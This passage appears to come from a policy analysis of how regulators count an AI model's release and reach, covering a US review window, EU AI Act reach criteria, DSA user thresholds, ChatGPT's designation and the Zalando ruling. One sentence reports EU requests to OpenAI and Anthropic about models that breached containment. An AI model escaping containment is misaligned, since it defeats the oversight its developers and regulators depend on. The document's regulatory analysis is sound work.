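Whether to count versions of a model separately or together depends on what the rule is for, because either choice opens a loophole if it applies everywhere. If a rule applies from ten million users and counts each version separately, a developer could sell three versions of one model to six million people each without any version reaching the threshold, although 18 million people would be using the model. If a rule requires one safety check before general release and treats all versions as one deployment, the check on Fable 5 would satisfy it, and the developer could later lift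 the cybersecurity safeguards for everyone without another check.

It seems best to add up users across all versions of a model but to check each version separately before access to it widens. Lifting a safeguard for an existing group of users should also count as widening access. The July text of the FRONTIER Act might partly achieve this by requiring a new report after a "substantial modification".

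Product names are little help in deciding which products to count together. Sol, Terra and Luna are separate models that share the number 5.6, while the "Pro" version of GPT-5.6 is Sol with a different setting, according to ndurner. A rule would have to be based on which products run on the same weights, which usually only the developer knows.

### Which release ends the government's 30 days

The executive order of 2 June was meant to create a standard process for dealings like those over GPT-5.6. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order's voluntary framework covers. Developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before a certain event, but published accounts disagree about what that event is.

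CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing models before releasing them to the public. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also refers to scrutiny "prior to public release", and Roytburg and Nolan write of "broader release". But *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, from the law firm McDermott, says the period ends when other partners get the model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues use "more broadly" in places in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, but explain that the next step is a narrower release to trusted partners.

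The order's text supports the narrower reading. In the version the White House published, the period runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. The next clause provides for developers and the government to select the remaining partners together. Neither clause mentions public release.

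A hypothetical developer plans to give a model to 40 partner companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order's text, the government can have access from 2 August, 30 days before the partners. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, the government's access would start on 1 September, the same day as the partners'. The 40 companies would then already have the model by the time the government found any flaw in it.

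Under the narrower reading, the order also sets no minimum or maximum time between release to partners and release to the public. The developer could open the model to everyone the next day or keep it restricted for a year. If public release were the event, the 30 days would cover the partner stage as well.

GPT-5.6 predates the framework but is a useful test case. By 26 June the government had been seeing the model for about a month, so a 30-day period under the order's text would have ended at about the time the 20 companies got access. But government testing continued until shortly before the public launch, so practice that summer was closer to the public-release reading than to the order's text.

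The text also has gaps. It measures the period from a planned release, which may be delayed. It does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage, although the sensible reading is that a public release would then end the period, since the public includes any possible partner. It also does not define "trusted partner", and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for selecting them. The length of the period was more disputed. According to BGR, a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

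The finished framework may answer these questions, but few people can check. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. By September, large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had largely been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not determine, among other things, which models it covers. A small developer that gives a powerful model to ten customers can't find out whether doing so counts as the event the framework applies to.

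### Telling the two apart from outside

A regulator could distinguish limited from general release by who chooses the users. In a limited release, the developer or the government picks them, while in a general release people sign up themselves. This test works for Mythos Preview in April, when outsiders needed Anthropic's agreement to join. It works less well as a programme grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. If a developer vetted 300,000 organisations and each gave access to 100 employees, 30 million people would be using a model still in limited release under this test.

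Another test is whether a stranger can get access without giving a special reason. If the developer refuses such requests unless someone decides to approve them, the release is limited. A regulator can check this without the developer's help by trying to open an account, which makes it the most practical of these tests. A developer could get around it with an application form that approves 99% of applicants within a minute, so the regulator would also need to know how many applicants are rejected.

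A single attempt to sign up can also give a misleading result. The October release notes in OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026) use the label "GA", for general availability, but describe a gradual rollout to paid and education plans. The label is fair because anyone can buy a Plus subscription, but a subscriber who looked on the first day might not have found the model. A regulator would need to check for access from several countries and on several days.

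Price also complicates the distinction, because charging for a system can sharply reduce the number of users even if the developer refuses no one. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra cost only until 22 June and planned to charge for use after that. Fable 5's restrictions also apply to requests rather than people. Anyone can open an account at once, but a question about exploiting a software flaw goes to the weaker model. By this test, Fable 5 is in general release for most purposes, but its hacking abilities are not.

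Whether a release is limited also depends on the resale terms. If one of the 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had been free to build the model into a popular app, millions of people could have used it within days. A contract that forbids this keeps the release limited in practice. Access through resellers does not by itself show that a release is general. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic still decided who was a partner. The regulator therefore has to read the contracts, which are usually confidential.

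Even a strict ban on resale doesn't limit what partners do with the model's output. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and many of the organisations that joined in June maintain software that other companies and governments rely on. If the model introduced a flaw into one of those patches and the partner missed it, the flaw could reach millions of computers whose owners never had access to the model.

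## Reach: how many people use a model

A regulator can know who may use a model without knowing how many people do. For harms that build up through wide use, such as a slight political slant, the number of users matters more than who may use the model. The EU AI Act takes this number into account as "reach", a term it does not define. A model's reach can be one reason to classify it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's most heavily regulated class. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

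### Reach in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model can enter this class in two ways. Its capabilities can match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Or the European Commission can use the criteria in *Annex XIII* to designate it as having "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of such models.

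Two of the criteria concern users. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, and this impact is presumed at 10,000 registered business users. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

Reaching 10,000 business customers has much less legal effect than passing the compute threshold. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold. Reaching 10,000 business customers doesn't in itself create new duties. The presumption settles only one criterion, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" that also considers factors such as the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider doesn't have to report its customer count either, since only training compute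 currently triggers the duty to notify, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission designates the model, the duties start when it informs the provider. Under Article 52, the provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

Counting businesses is also a crude way to measure reach. The model need only be available to them, so a firm that registered but never sent a request still counts. A translator who works alone counts as much as a bank with 40,000 staff, so a model available to 10,000 translators would meet the presumption, while one available to 9,999 banks would not. Article 52 lets the Commission specify and update the criteria, so it could add a figure for end-users without a new law.

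### Whether popularity alone is enough

It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model that is popular but not advanced. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach or to actual or foreseeable harm. On a literal reading, reach only increases a risk that comes from high-impact capabilities, and a model with ordinary capabilities poses no systemic risk however many people use it. The Commission's guidelines rely on the same phrase when they allow a provider to contest a model's classification by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities.

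Other parts of the Act support the opposite view. Recital 111 covers models with high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", and Article 51 accepts equivalent impact as an alternative to equivalent capabilities. If only advanced models could qualify, the words "or an impact" would have no effect. The European Commission's March 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, lists reach as one way a model below the state of the art may pose systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues also consider a reach criterion legally feasible. Their reading seems better, but a provider that the Commission designated for popularity alone would have a serious argument to take to the EU's Court of Justice.

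The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its reach. Its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it first used them on 29 August to demand information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, also reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, but mentions no designation.

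One likely reason is that the models behind the best-known chat assistants probably exceed 10^25 operations anyway, so designating them would change nothing. Designation would matter more for a small, cheap model with millions of free users.

### Whom to count

The Commission's guidelines cover the procedure for designation but not how to measure reach. The study by Röttger and colleagues, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, proposes a method. It is one of six reports by outside experts that the Commission released to inform the Act's implementation. The proposal has no legal force, so providers don't have to report anything under it.

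In the study, reach covers only people who interact with a model directly. A programmer who sends requests through an API counts, but someone whose email passes through an AI spam filter does not. If indirect exposure counted, every major model would reach every internet user, and the number would no longer distinguish one model from another.

This is a good reason not to count everyone who sees a model's output, but a weaker reason to leave out the people it makes decisions about. A bank, for example, knows how many loan applications its software has scored. The proposed definition counts the loan officers who use the software but not the applicants, even though a bias in the model would mainly hurt the applicants. This gap is less serious in Europe, where other parts of the Act regulate lending and hiring, than it would be under a law that relied on reach alone.

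The study also leaves out individuals who run a model on their own machines for personal use. Röttger and colleagues expect them to add little to a total in the millions and think it impractical to make them file reports. A company that hosts a model for its staff is not exempt.

The study does not cover use in critical settings because that concerns where a model operates rather than how many people use it. It also counts users regardless of what they ask, so someone who wants recipes counts as much as someone who wants advice on how to vote, even though political slant is one of the study's main examples of harm.

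### The three counts

A provider would report up to three numbers every month for each general-purpose model it offers. Since the Act concerns the Union, the counts would probably cover only users there.

| What the provider counts | Where | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| registered users | sites and apps with accounts | small, since one account is usually one person |
| IP addresses, which identify internet connections | sites and apps that people can use without an account | one person may use several addresses |
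| API accounts | software that sends requests to the model | one account may serve many people |

A user, address or account counts only if it sends more than N requests to the model in a period T. Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T. They leave N open but want it above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. If N were 5, a person would have to send at least six requests in a month to count.

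Counting users by IP address can overstate or understate the total. One person may appear under several addresses, as the study notes, but a household or an office often shares one. A VPN, which routes a connection through another place, can also make a user in Lyon appear to be in New York, which would remove them from the EU count.

For APIs, Röttger and colleagues considered counting keys or requests instead of accounts. Keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself, are not tied to one model, and a single customer can create many of them. A single customer can also send a very large number of requests. Counting accounts avoids both problems but can greatly understate the number of people, because it misses those who use the model through a customer's app. To correct for this, the study would have the app's provider report its users separately.

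That remedy may go beyond the Act. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" more broadly than the Act does, and they don't address whether the Act permits such reporting duties. According to Mondaq, the Commission's power to demand information about models covers providers of general-purpose models and their compliance with their duties. Most app makers are not such providers, so the Commission might get the developer's numbers but not the app makers', which it would need to correct the API count.

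### Two thresholds, for different purposes

The study proposes a low threshold for deciding which companies must report and a much higher one for deciding when a model's reach matters.

The reporting threshold would apply to a company's total users across all the general-purpose models it offers. Röttger and colleagues think a threshold in the thousands would be plausible and would cover hundreds of companies. They reject revenue and number of employees as tests because a small company can have many users. A company that crossed the threshold would keep reporting until it could show that its number of users had fallen below it.

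The authority would then add up the reports for each model and compare the total with the "trigger" threshold, which the study suggests should be in the millions. The total would be one factor in the Commission's assessment, and exceeding the threshold would not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class.

Röttger and colleagues can't give more precise thresholds because nobody outside the companies knows how many users each model has in the EU. They expect a few models to have many millions of users and many more to have very few. They propose starting the reporting several months before fixing the thresholds. The authority could then choose a reporting threshold that covers, say, 90% of users or the 100 largest providers.

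### Downloads and surveys

A regulator would still need reports from companies, because the public measures that Röttger and colleagues considered don't show how many people in the EU used a given model last month, or when that number crossed a threshold. These measures were downloads and likes on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, as well as search volume, social media mentions, academic citations and news coverage. They all reflect popularity of some kind, but one download could serve a single hobbyist or an app with a million users. Download counts also leave out models whose weights are private, and a company could easily manipulate some of the other measures, such as social media mentions.

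Surveys would let the regulator measure reach without relying on the companies, but most people don't know which model they are using. They may know they use ChatGPT but not whether gpt-4o-2024-08-06 answered them. A model's popularity also changes quickly, so the regulator would have to survey a large, representative sample perhaps every month, which would be expensive. A provider can get the same information from its own records.

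### A worked count

In an invented example, every EU user of a model makes more than N requests in one month. One of these users is an API account belonging to the maker of a popular app.

| Reported number | Users |
| --- | --- |
| registered users of the developer's chat service | 1,800,000 |
| unregistered addresses on the chat service | 500,000 |
| API accounts | 12,000 |
| users of the app | 2,000,000 |
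| total | 4,312,000 |

If 400,000 of the app's users also use the chat service, the total counts them twice. When the authority corrects for this, the total falls from 4,312,000 to 3,912,000, which puts the model below a trigger threshold of 4 million. Any overlap of more than 312,000 people, or about 16% of the app's users, would have the same effect.

Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. They are clearly right about the API account that powers the app, which adds only one "user" to a total that already includes the app's 2 million users. They also mention people who use both a provider's chat service and its API, and there can be at most 12,000 of them here. But people who use the same model through different companies make up 9% of the total in this example, and the study gives no data on how common such overlap is. A 9% error matters for models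 close to the threshold, whose providers have the most reason to dispute the count, though it would not matter for a model with 40 million users.

Missing reports could cause larger errors. If the app's maker failed to report, the total would fall to 2,312,000. The count can also miss small apps. Suppose 100 of the other API accounts each power an app with 4,000 users, the reporting threshold is 5,000, and these people use the model nowhere else. None of the 100 companies would report, so the count would miss 400,000 people. If we remove the overlap and include these people, the model again has about 4.3 million users.

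Correcting the overlap is difficult because the chat service and the app belong to different companies. They could compare scrambled versions of their users' email addresses, but that would mean processing the personal data of millions of people to produce one statistic, and the unregistered users may not have given an address. A survey might work better. People know which apps they use, though often not which models, so a sample of the app's users could show how many also use the chat service. The authority would need to correct for overlap only for models near the threshold.

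The same model could meet the presumption in Annex XIII regardless of the overlap. If each of the 12,000 API accounts belongs to a different EU business, the model has passed the threshold of 10,000, even though these accounts make up less than 0.3% of the reported total.

### Updates and replacements

Counting users per model requires a rule for when an updated model becomes a new one. Röttger and colleagues use gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an example of a model, which suggests counting each dated version separately. The Commission's guidelines define a model more broadly. Under them, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities, and anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model.

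However, adding up each version's users can overcount them. If a developer with 6 million users moves everyone to an update mid-month, both versions may have 6 million users that month, and the sum would be 12 million. The developer can avoid this by matching accounts across versions before it reports. It should also apply N to each person's combined requests. Otherwise, with N at 5, someone who sent three requests to each version would not be counted for either.

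Counting versions from the same pre-training run together removes an easy way to stay below the threshold. It measures exposure to bias imperfectly, since an update may remove one slant or introduce another, but the versions probably share many of their biases.

The same problem arises when other companies modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An app maker that lightly adapts a model would fall well below that threshold. It would make sense to add the app's users to the original model's total, but the guidelines don't address how to count them.

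A new pre-training run would set the count back to zero, even if the developer moved its whole chat service to the new model overnight. That model would have millions of users on its first day, but under monthly reporting the Commission might not see the number for weeks, and designation would take longer. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and was rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra by October. At that pace, a developer might replace a designated model before being able to ask for the first reassessment.

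A rule could instead count a service's existing users toward any model that takes over the service. The developer would then know before the switch whether the new model would exceed the threshold, and the regulator could require checks in advance. This forecast would be fairly reliable because the service already has those users.

### Products that switch between models

Some products select a model for each request. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. A person who triggers the classifiers often enough would count as a user of Opus 4.8 without having chosen it. The provider can count such users if it records which model answered, but the total may depend heavily on how often someone must use a model to count as a user.

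A service might have 10 million users who each send 20 requests a month, and route 18 of each person's requests to a small model and the two hardest to a large one. If a person must send a model at least N requests a month to count as its user, both models reach 10 million people when N is 1. When N is 5, the small model still reaches 10 million but the large one reaches nobody, although it answers 20 million requests a month. If people take the large model's answers more seriously because the questions are harder, the higher N would leave out the model that influences each user more.

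A developer could use switching to avoid the reach threshold. If it spread the 10 million people evenly over three separately trained models and kept each person on one of them, no model would have more than about 3.3 million users. Training three large models would be expensive, but three small ones might not be, and a reach criterion would add most to the compute threshold by covering small, popular models.

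The authority could detect this by also asking how many people use the whole service, much as EU law on online platforms does with its threshold of 45 million users. It could then demand figures for each model. The service's total could not replace those figures, because designation under the AI Act applies to a model.

Reach is also a poor measure for products in which one person directs many agents, since someone with a thousand agents still counts as one user. The European Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating the models behind agents.

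### Would reach distract from dangerous capabilities?

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a reach criterion could dilute the Act's focus on the most dangerous capabilities. It would bring in weaker but popular models, and the regulator would need experts on social effects as well as on security. Rules about bias are also more politically contentious. The researchers leave it to others to weigh these drawbacks.

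If the trigger were several million EU users, and most models that popular already exceeded the compute threshold, the Commission would probably have only a few more models to supervise. Hundreds of companies would send in monthly figures, but the study proposes a simple spreadsheet for this, and adding up user counts does not require staff who can test a model for hacking skills.

The objection is stronger when applied to what happens after designation. The Act has a single class for systemic risk, so a popular model of modest ability would face the same duties as the most advanced one. Protecting its weights from theft would do little for the public, because a thief would gain little from them. The bias that justified the designation might get less attention, because the third draft of the code of practice listed risks to democratic processes and to non-discrimination only as further risks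 that providers might consider. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties are general enough to cover bias, and that the reports required by the code could include tests for it. But under that draft, a provider could still have concentrated on capability risks.

The regulator's work has also concentrated on capabilities. Only one of the five areas the scientific panel discussed in November 2026, "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", is close to the harms Röttger and colleagues describe. The others were evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Moving experts from loss of control to political slant would be hard to defend in the year of the attack on Hugging Face.

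A narrower duty would avoid most of this conflict. A provider whose model passed the reach threshold would have to test it for bias and report the results to the regulator, without taking on the security duties meant for dangerous models. This would probably require an amendment to the Act, because designating a model currently triggers all the systemic-risk duties.

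## Active users: a count with legal force

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission consider a model's end-users, but it doesn't set a number of end-users that triggers legal consequences. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does set a user threshold, placing its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission has applied this threshold since April 2023 to services such as TikTok, Wikipedia and Google Search, and it added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The proposed measure of reach would count users of a model rather than a service, but it would raise many of the same practical problems.

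### The 45 million threshold

The DSA covers services that transmit or store other people's information. Once a platform or search engine reaches 45 million users, the Commission can designate it as "very large". Its provider must then assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public health and children. It must also undergo an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of the provider's worldwide annual revenue.

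The threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review of how the threshold has worked, traces it to the idea that services this large cause societal risks different in scope and impact from those of smaller ones. The Commission must adjust the number if the population rises or falls by at least 5% (about 22 million people) from its 2020 level, but by October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million. The Commission concluded that the threshold was well calibrated because it had captured the kinds of services legislators had in mind, and more of them than they expected, though this doesn't show that a tenth of the population is a better cutoff than a twentieth.

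Since February 2023, providers have had to publish their average number of monthly users every six months, calculated over the previous six months. The Commission can ask how a company calculated its number, and it can rely on other data if it gives the company a chance to respond. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation.

These steps take time even when nobody disagrees. Suppose a new service has 20 million users in its first month and gains 10 million more each month. It passes 45 million in the fourth month, but its six-month average reaches 45 million only at the end of the sixth. If the company publishes the figure at once and the Commission takes two months to designate the service, the duties start four months later, at the end of the twelfth month.

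### Who is an active recipient

The DSA calls a user an "active recipient". On a platform, this is anyone who asks the platform to host something or sees what it hosts. On a search engine, it is someone who submits a query and is then "exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface".

The European Commission's non-binding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains how to apply these definitions. Someone who scrolls through a marketplace without logging in or buying anything counts, and so do traders and advertisers. Where possible, companies should count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop only once, but the DSA doesn't permit them to track people for this purpose. Companies may leave out bots they can identify.

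Two honest companies with the same audience could therefore publish different numbers. A service that requires a login can remove most duplicates, while an open website has to estimate. For example, the European Commission's list of designated services shows LinkedIn with 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. The logged-in users alone put LinkedIn only 200,000 above the threshold, and its true margin depends on how many different people made the logged-out visits.

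The guidance is also unclear about how to count occasional users. It refers to a monthly average, but under it the information platforms publish should also reflect everyone who used the service at least once in the previous six months. If 30 million people visit a site every month and another 60 million visit once each, spread evenly over the six months, the monthly average is 40 million but the six-month total is 90 million. The law's wording, "average monthly", supports the lower figure, which would keep this site off the list.

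### ChatGPT's ten-month wait

OpenAI publishes a count for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web, but not for the rest of ChatGPT.

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

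The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The average for the period to March 2025 was 3.7 million short of the 45 million threshold. Use was growing so fast that search had probably passed the threshold in individual months by then, but the threshold applies only to the average.

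OpenAI disclosed the 120.4 million figure in October 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT about ten months later and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The online shop Shein, by contrast, reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. Shein was plainly a marketplace, so the Commission had little to decide except whether it was big enough.

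Nobody seems to have seriously disputed that ChatGPT was big enough too. Even if OpenAI's October figure was twice the true number, search would still have had 60 million users. *Searching for Answers* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article in favour of designation, called the numerical case "unambiguous" and treated classification as the open question. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman acknowledged that OpenAI's published numbers were above the threshold, but said that language models needed "case-by-case" analysis, according to GDN Online.

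The Commission had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was and which part of it to count. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Jahangir (2025) noted in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* that the search feature could be a separate service or part of the chatbot. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers put much the same question to the Commission in February 2026.

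The designation process is too slow for a rule meant to apply before a model is widely used. Between the October disclosure and the figure the Commission used for designation, ChatGPT search gained almost 39 million monthly users, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public. ChatGPT was still regulated during this time, but with the lighter duties of an ordinary search engine, which is how both OpenAI and the Commission had treated it since 2024.

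### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Under the DSA, a search engine is an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT's web search fits the second part well because, as Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform*, "any format" includes a written answer with links. A recital of the AI Act also expressly describes chatbots that search websites and combine the results into a single answer. Some publishers block ChatGPT's crawler, but the words "in principle" allow for such gaps, and Google doesn't index the whole web either.

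Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that search is now fully integrated into ChatGPT and people can make it their browser's default. They had argued for the search engine label three years earlier, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access.

Joan Barata, a law professor whom Jahangir interviewed, thought that only some of ChatGPT's features were search in the strict sense. He distinguished helping someone search from delivering an elaborated answer, even one based on a search. He also doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's three categories of intermediary: services that transmit information, store it temporarily, or host it. A 2023 paper by Hacker and colleagues, which Lorente and Gardhouse discuss, gives a reason for that doubt. A social network hosts text its users wrote, whereas a chatbot's text comes from the model.

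Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT does host its users' prompts and the "custom GPTs" that paying customers build and share. This is true, but it has little to do with searching. Their stronger point is that the DSA never assigns search engines to any of the three categories. Google Search also fits them awkwardly, and it is still considered a search engine.

The search engine label is much harder to justify when ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that retrieving facts from a model's parameters is enough like consulting an index. But the model isn't searching any websites when it does this, and the definition of an active recipient requires "indexed" information. On their reading, a downloaded model running offline could count as a search engine.

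They would also count every ChatGPT user towards the threshold, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search and, by a figure they cite, does so for at least 46% of prompts. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with an index. If each prompt had an independent 46% chance of triggering a search, someone who sent five prompts in a month would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one. Real prompts aren't independent, since a programmer who uses ChatGPT only to fix code may rarely trigger a search. Still, the number of search users could be fairly close to the number of regular users. Vermeulen and Lemoine, however, call the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU user base. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its total number of EU users.

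The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform because it offers custom GPTs, which any registered user can find and use. It would then have needed the number of people who use custom GPTs, which isn't public. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes another drawback of the platform label. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so applying it to a chatbot could imply that the chatbot's own answers are somebody else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, with corresponding duties.

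The European Commission described ChatGPT as "hybrid" but designated it only as a search engine. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says that ChatGPT qualifies because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web".

### What the designation covers

The Commission counted the users of ChatGPT search but designated "ChatGPT". It had not published the decision by early November 2026, so outsiders disagree about how much of the chatbot the new duties cover. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision doesn't separate ChatGPT's functions. They add that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function.

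If the narrow reading is right, the designation would not cover any political slant in ChatGPT's conversations, even though such slant is one of the harms that make the number of users matter.

When the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, it counted only the 51.7 million people who used Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public, and left out private messaging, WKZO reported. Separating these uses is easier than separating search from other uses of ChatGPT. Both users and the company can easily tell a channel from a private message, but a ChatGPT conversation can begin with a web search and continue for an hour without another.

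Designation may matter most when OpenAI changes ChatGPT. Very large services must assess risks before introducing functions likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks, so a major update to ChatGPT could require an assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this duty to be especially significant for AI providers because their systems change quickly. The user threshold takes a long time to apply, but after designation, later assessments don't require a new user count.

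### Numbers that companies supply

The Commission warns in its list that the user figures come from the providers and that it may still assess their methods. For several services, the method could determine whether they meet the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform, reported 46.6 million users, so a fall of 3.5% would put it below the threshold. A stricter way of removing bots or duplicate accounts might have the same effect, even if no one left. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, Reddit reported "no more than" 57.2 million, which is an upper limit rather than a count. For Booking.com, the list shows only "above 45".

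Companies near the threshold have good reason to choose the method that produces the lowest number. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs one large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year.

The Commission doesn't have to accept a low figure from a company. Its first designations, in April 2023, relied on the numbers that companies had published. Pornhub was not designated then, but the Commission designated it that December, and the list marks its figure of "above 45" million as the Commission's own finding. A regulator without this power could not designate a service while its owner reported a number below the threshold.

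The Commission may also end a designation after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. It did so for Stripchat, another pornographic site, on 27 May 2025, about 17 months after designating it, and the extra duties stopped four months later. But a company can't end an investigation by losing users. The Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat on the day it ended the designation, and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

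### Zalando and the visitors who might have seen something

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, brought the main court case about counting users. It sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods through a Partner Programme. Only the partners' listings make it a platform under the DSA, because a shop that displays its own goods isn't hosting anyone else's information. Zalando said about 30 million people a month counted as users of the platform. The Commission counted everyone who visited the site, more than 83 million.

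The General Court sided with the Commission in Case T-348/23 on 3 September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) explains that when Zalando and a partner sold the same item, both offers shared one product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen a partner's information, so the Commission could treat all visitors as having seen it.

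Zalando had derived its 30 million from the value of the partners' sales, which is a poor measure of exposure. Someone who looks at twenty partner products and buys none adds nothing to sales but is an active recipient under the Commission's guidance. The 83 million is too high, because it must include some people who looked only at Zalando's own goods. Nobody could know how many people had seen partner listings, so the court, without finding that all 83 million had, put the consequences of that uncertainty on Zalando, which had designed the pages and kept the records.

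Zalando also argued that the rules were too uncertain to be lawful, but the court rejected this argument. The company said it would appeal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization*). There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026. The Commission's list now shows two figures for Zalando, 74.5 million for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. If a higher court accepted the second figure, Zalando would be well below the threshold.

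The judgment affects AI products because many of them mix functions. OpenAI can separate search from chat because its systems record when ChatGPT looks something up. A company whose assistant mixed the two without keeping such records could have to count all of its users. The ruling therefore gives AI companies with modest search use a reason to keep good records, but a company that already has 100 million search users gains nothing by separating them from its other users.

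### What a regulator needs before a count can bind

Before a user count can impose duties on an AI product, the law needs a counting rule that two companies would apply the same way. The rule must specify what a person has to do to count, over what period, and how to treat duplicates and software. The 2023 guidance lets companies leave out bots, which made sense when bots were mostly a nuisance. An AI agent that runs searches for someone also looks like a bot, but that person asked for the results and will probably read them. A rule for AI should count that person once, however many agents they use.

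The law must also specify whether it counts the users of a model, a feature or a whole service, and whether the duties cover the same thing. The Commission left this question open until ChatGPT search was far above the threshold. It could have started earlier, because the figure of 41.3 million users was public in spring 2025. If the DSA had required a decision on classification once a service reached half the threshold, the Commission would have had about six months to decide before OpenAI reported 120.4 million.

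The regulator needs access to the data behind a published number and the power to replace that number with its own. It also needs a default rule for when information is missing. The Zalando approach, which counts everyone when the company can't separate its users, works only if the company knows its total number of users. It would fail for a model sold through an API, because the developer doesn't have that number.

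Finally, regulators need a way to remove services from the list, or a service that was briefly popular would keep its duties forever. The DSA removes a service only after a full year below the threshold, which prevents one like Roblox from gaining and losing its duties whenever its audience changes by a few percent. A year would be too long for a count tied to a single model, because developers replace models quickly, so this rule works better when users are counted per service.

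## Amount of use: requests, computing and running copies

A count of people can miss a large amount of use because it doesn't measure how many agents each person runs. In 2026, Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, published his bill for using OpenAI's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, three people working on the project sent 7.6 million requests to the models in 30 days, through roughly 100 copies of the coding agent Codex. They used 603 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The charges were all on Steinberger's account, so a count of API accounts would have recorded one user.

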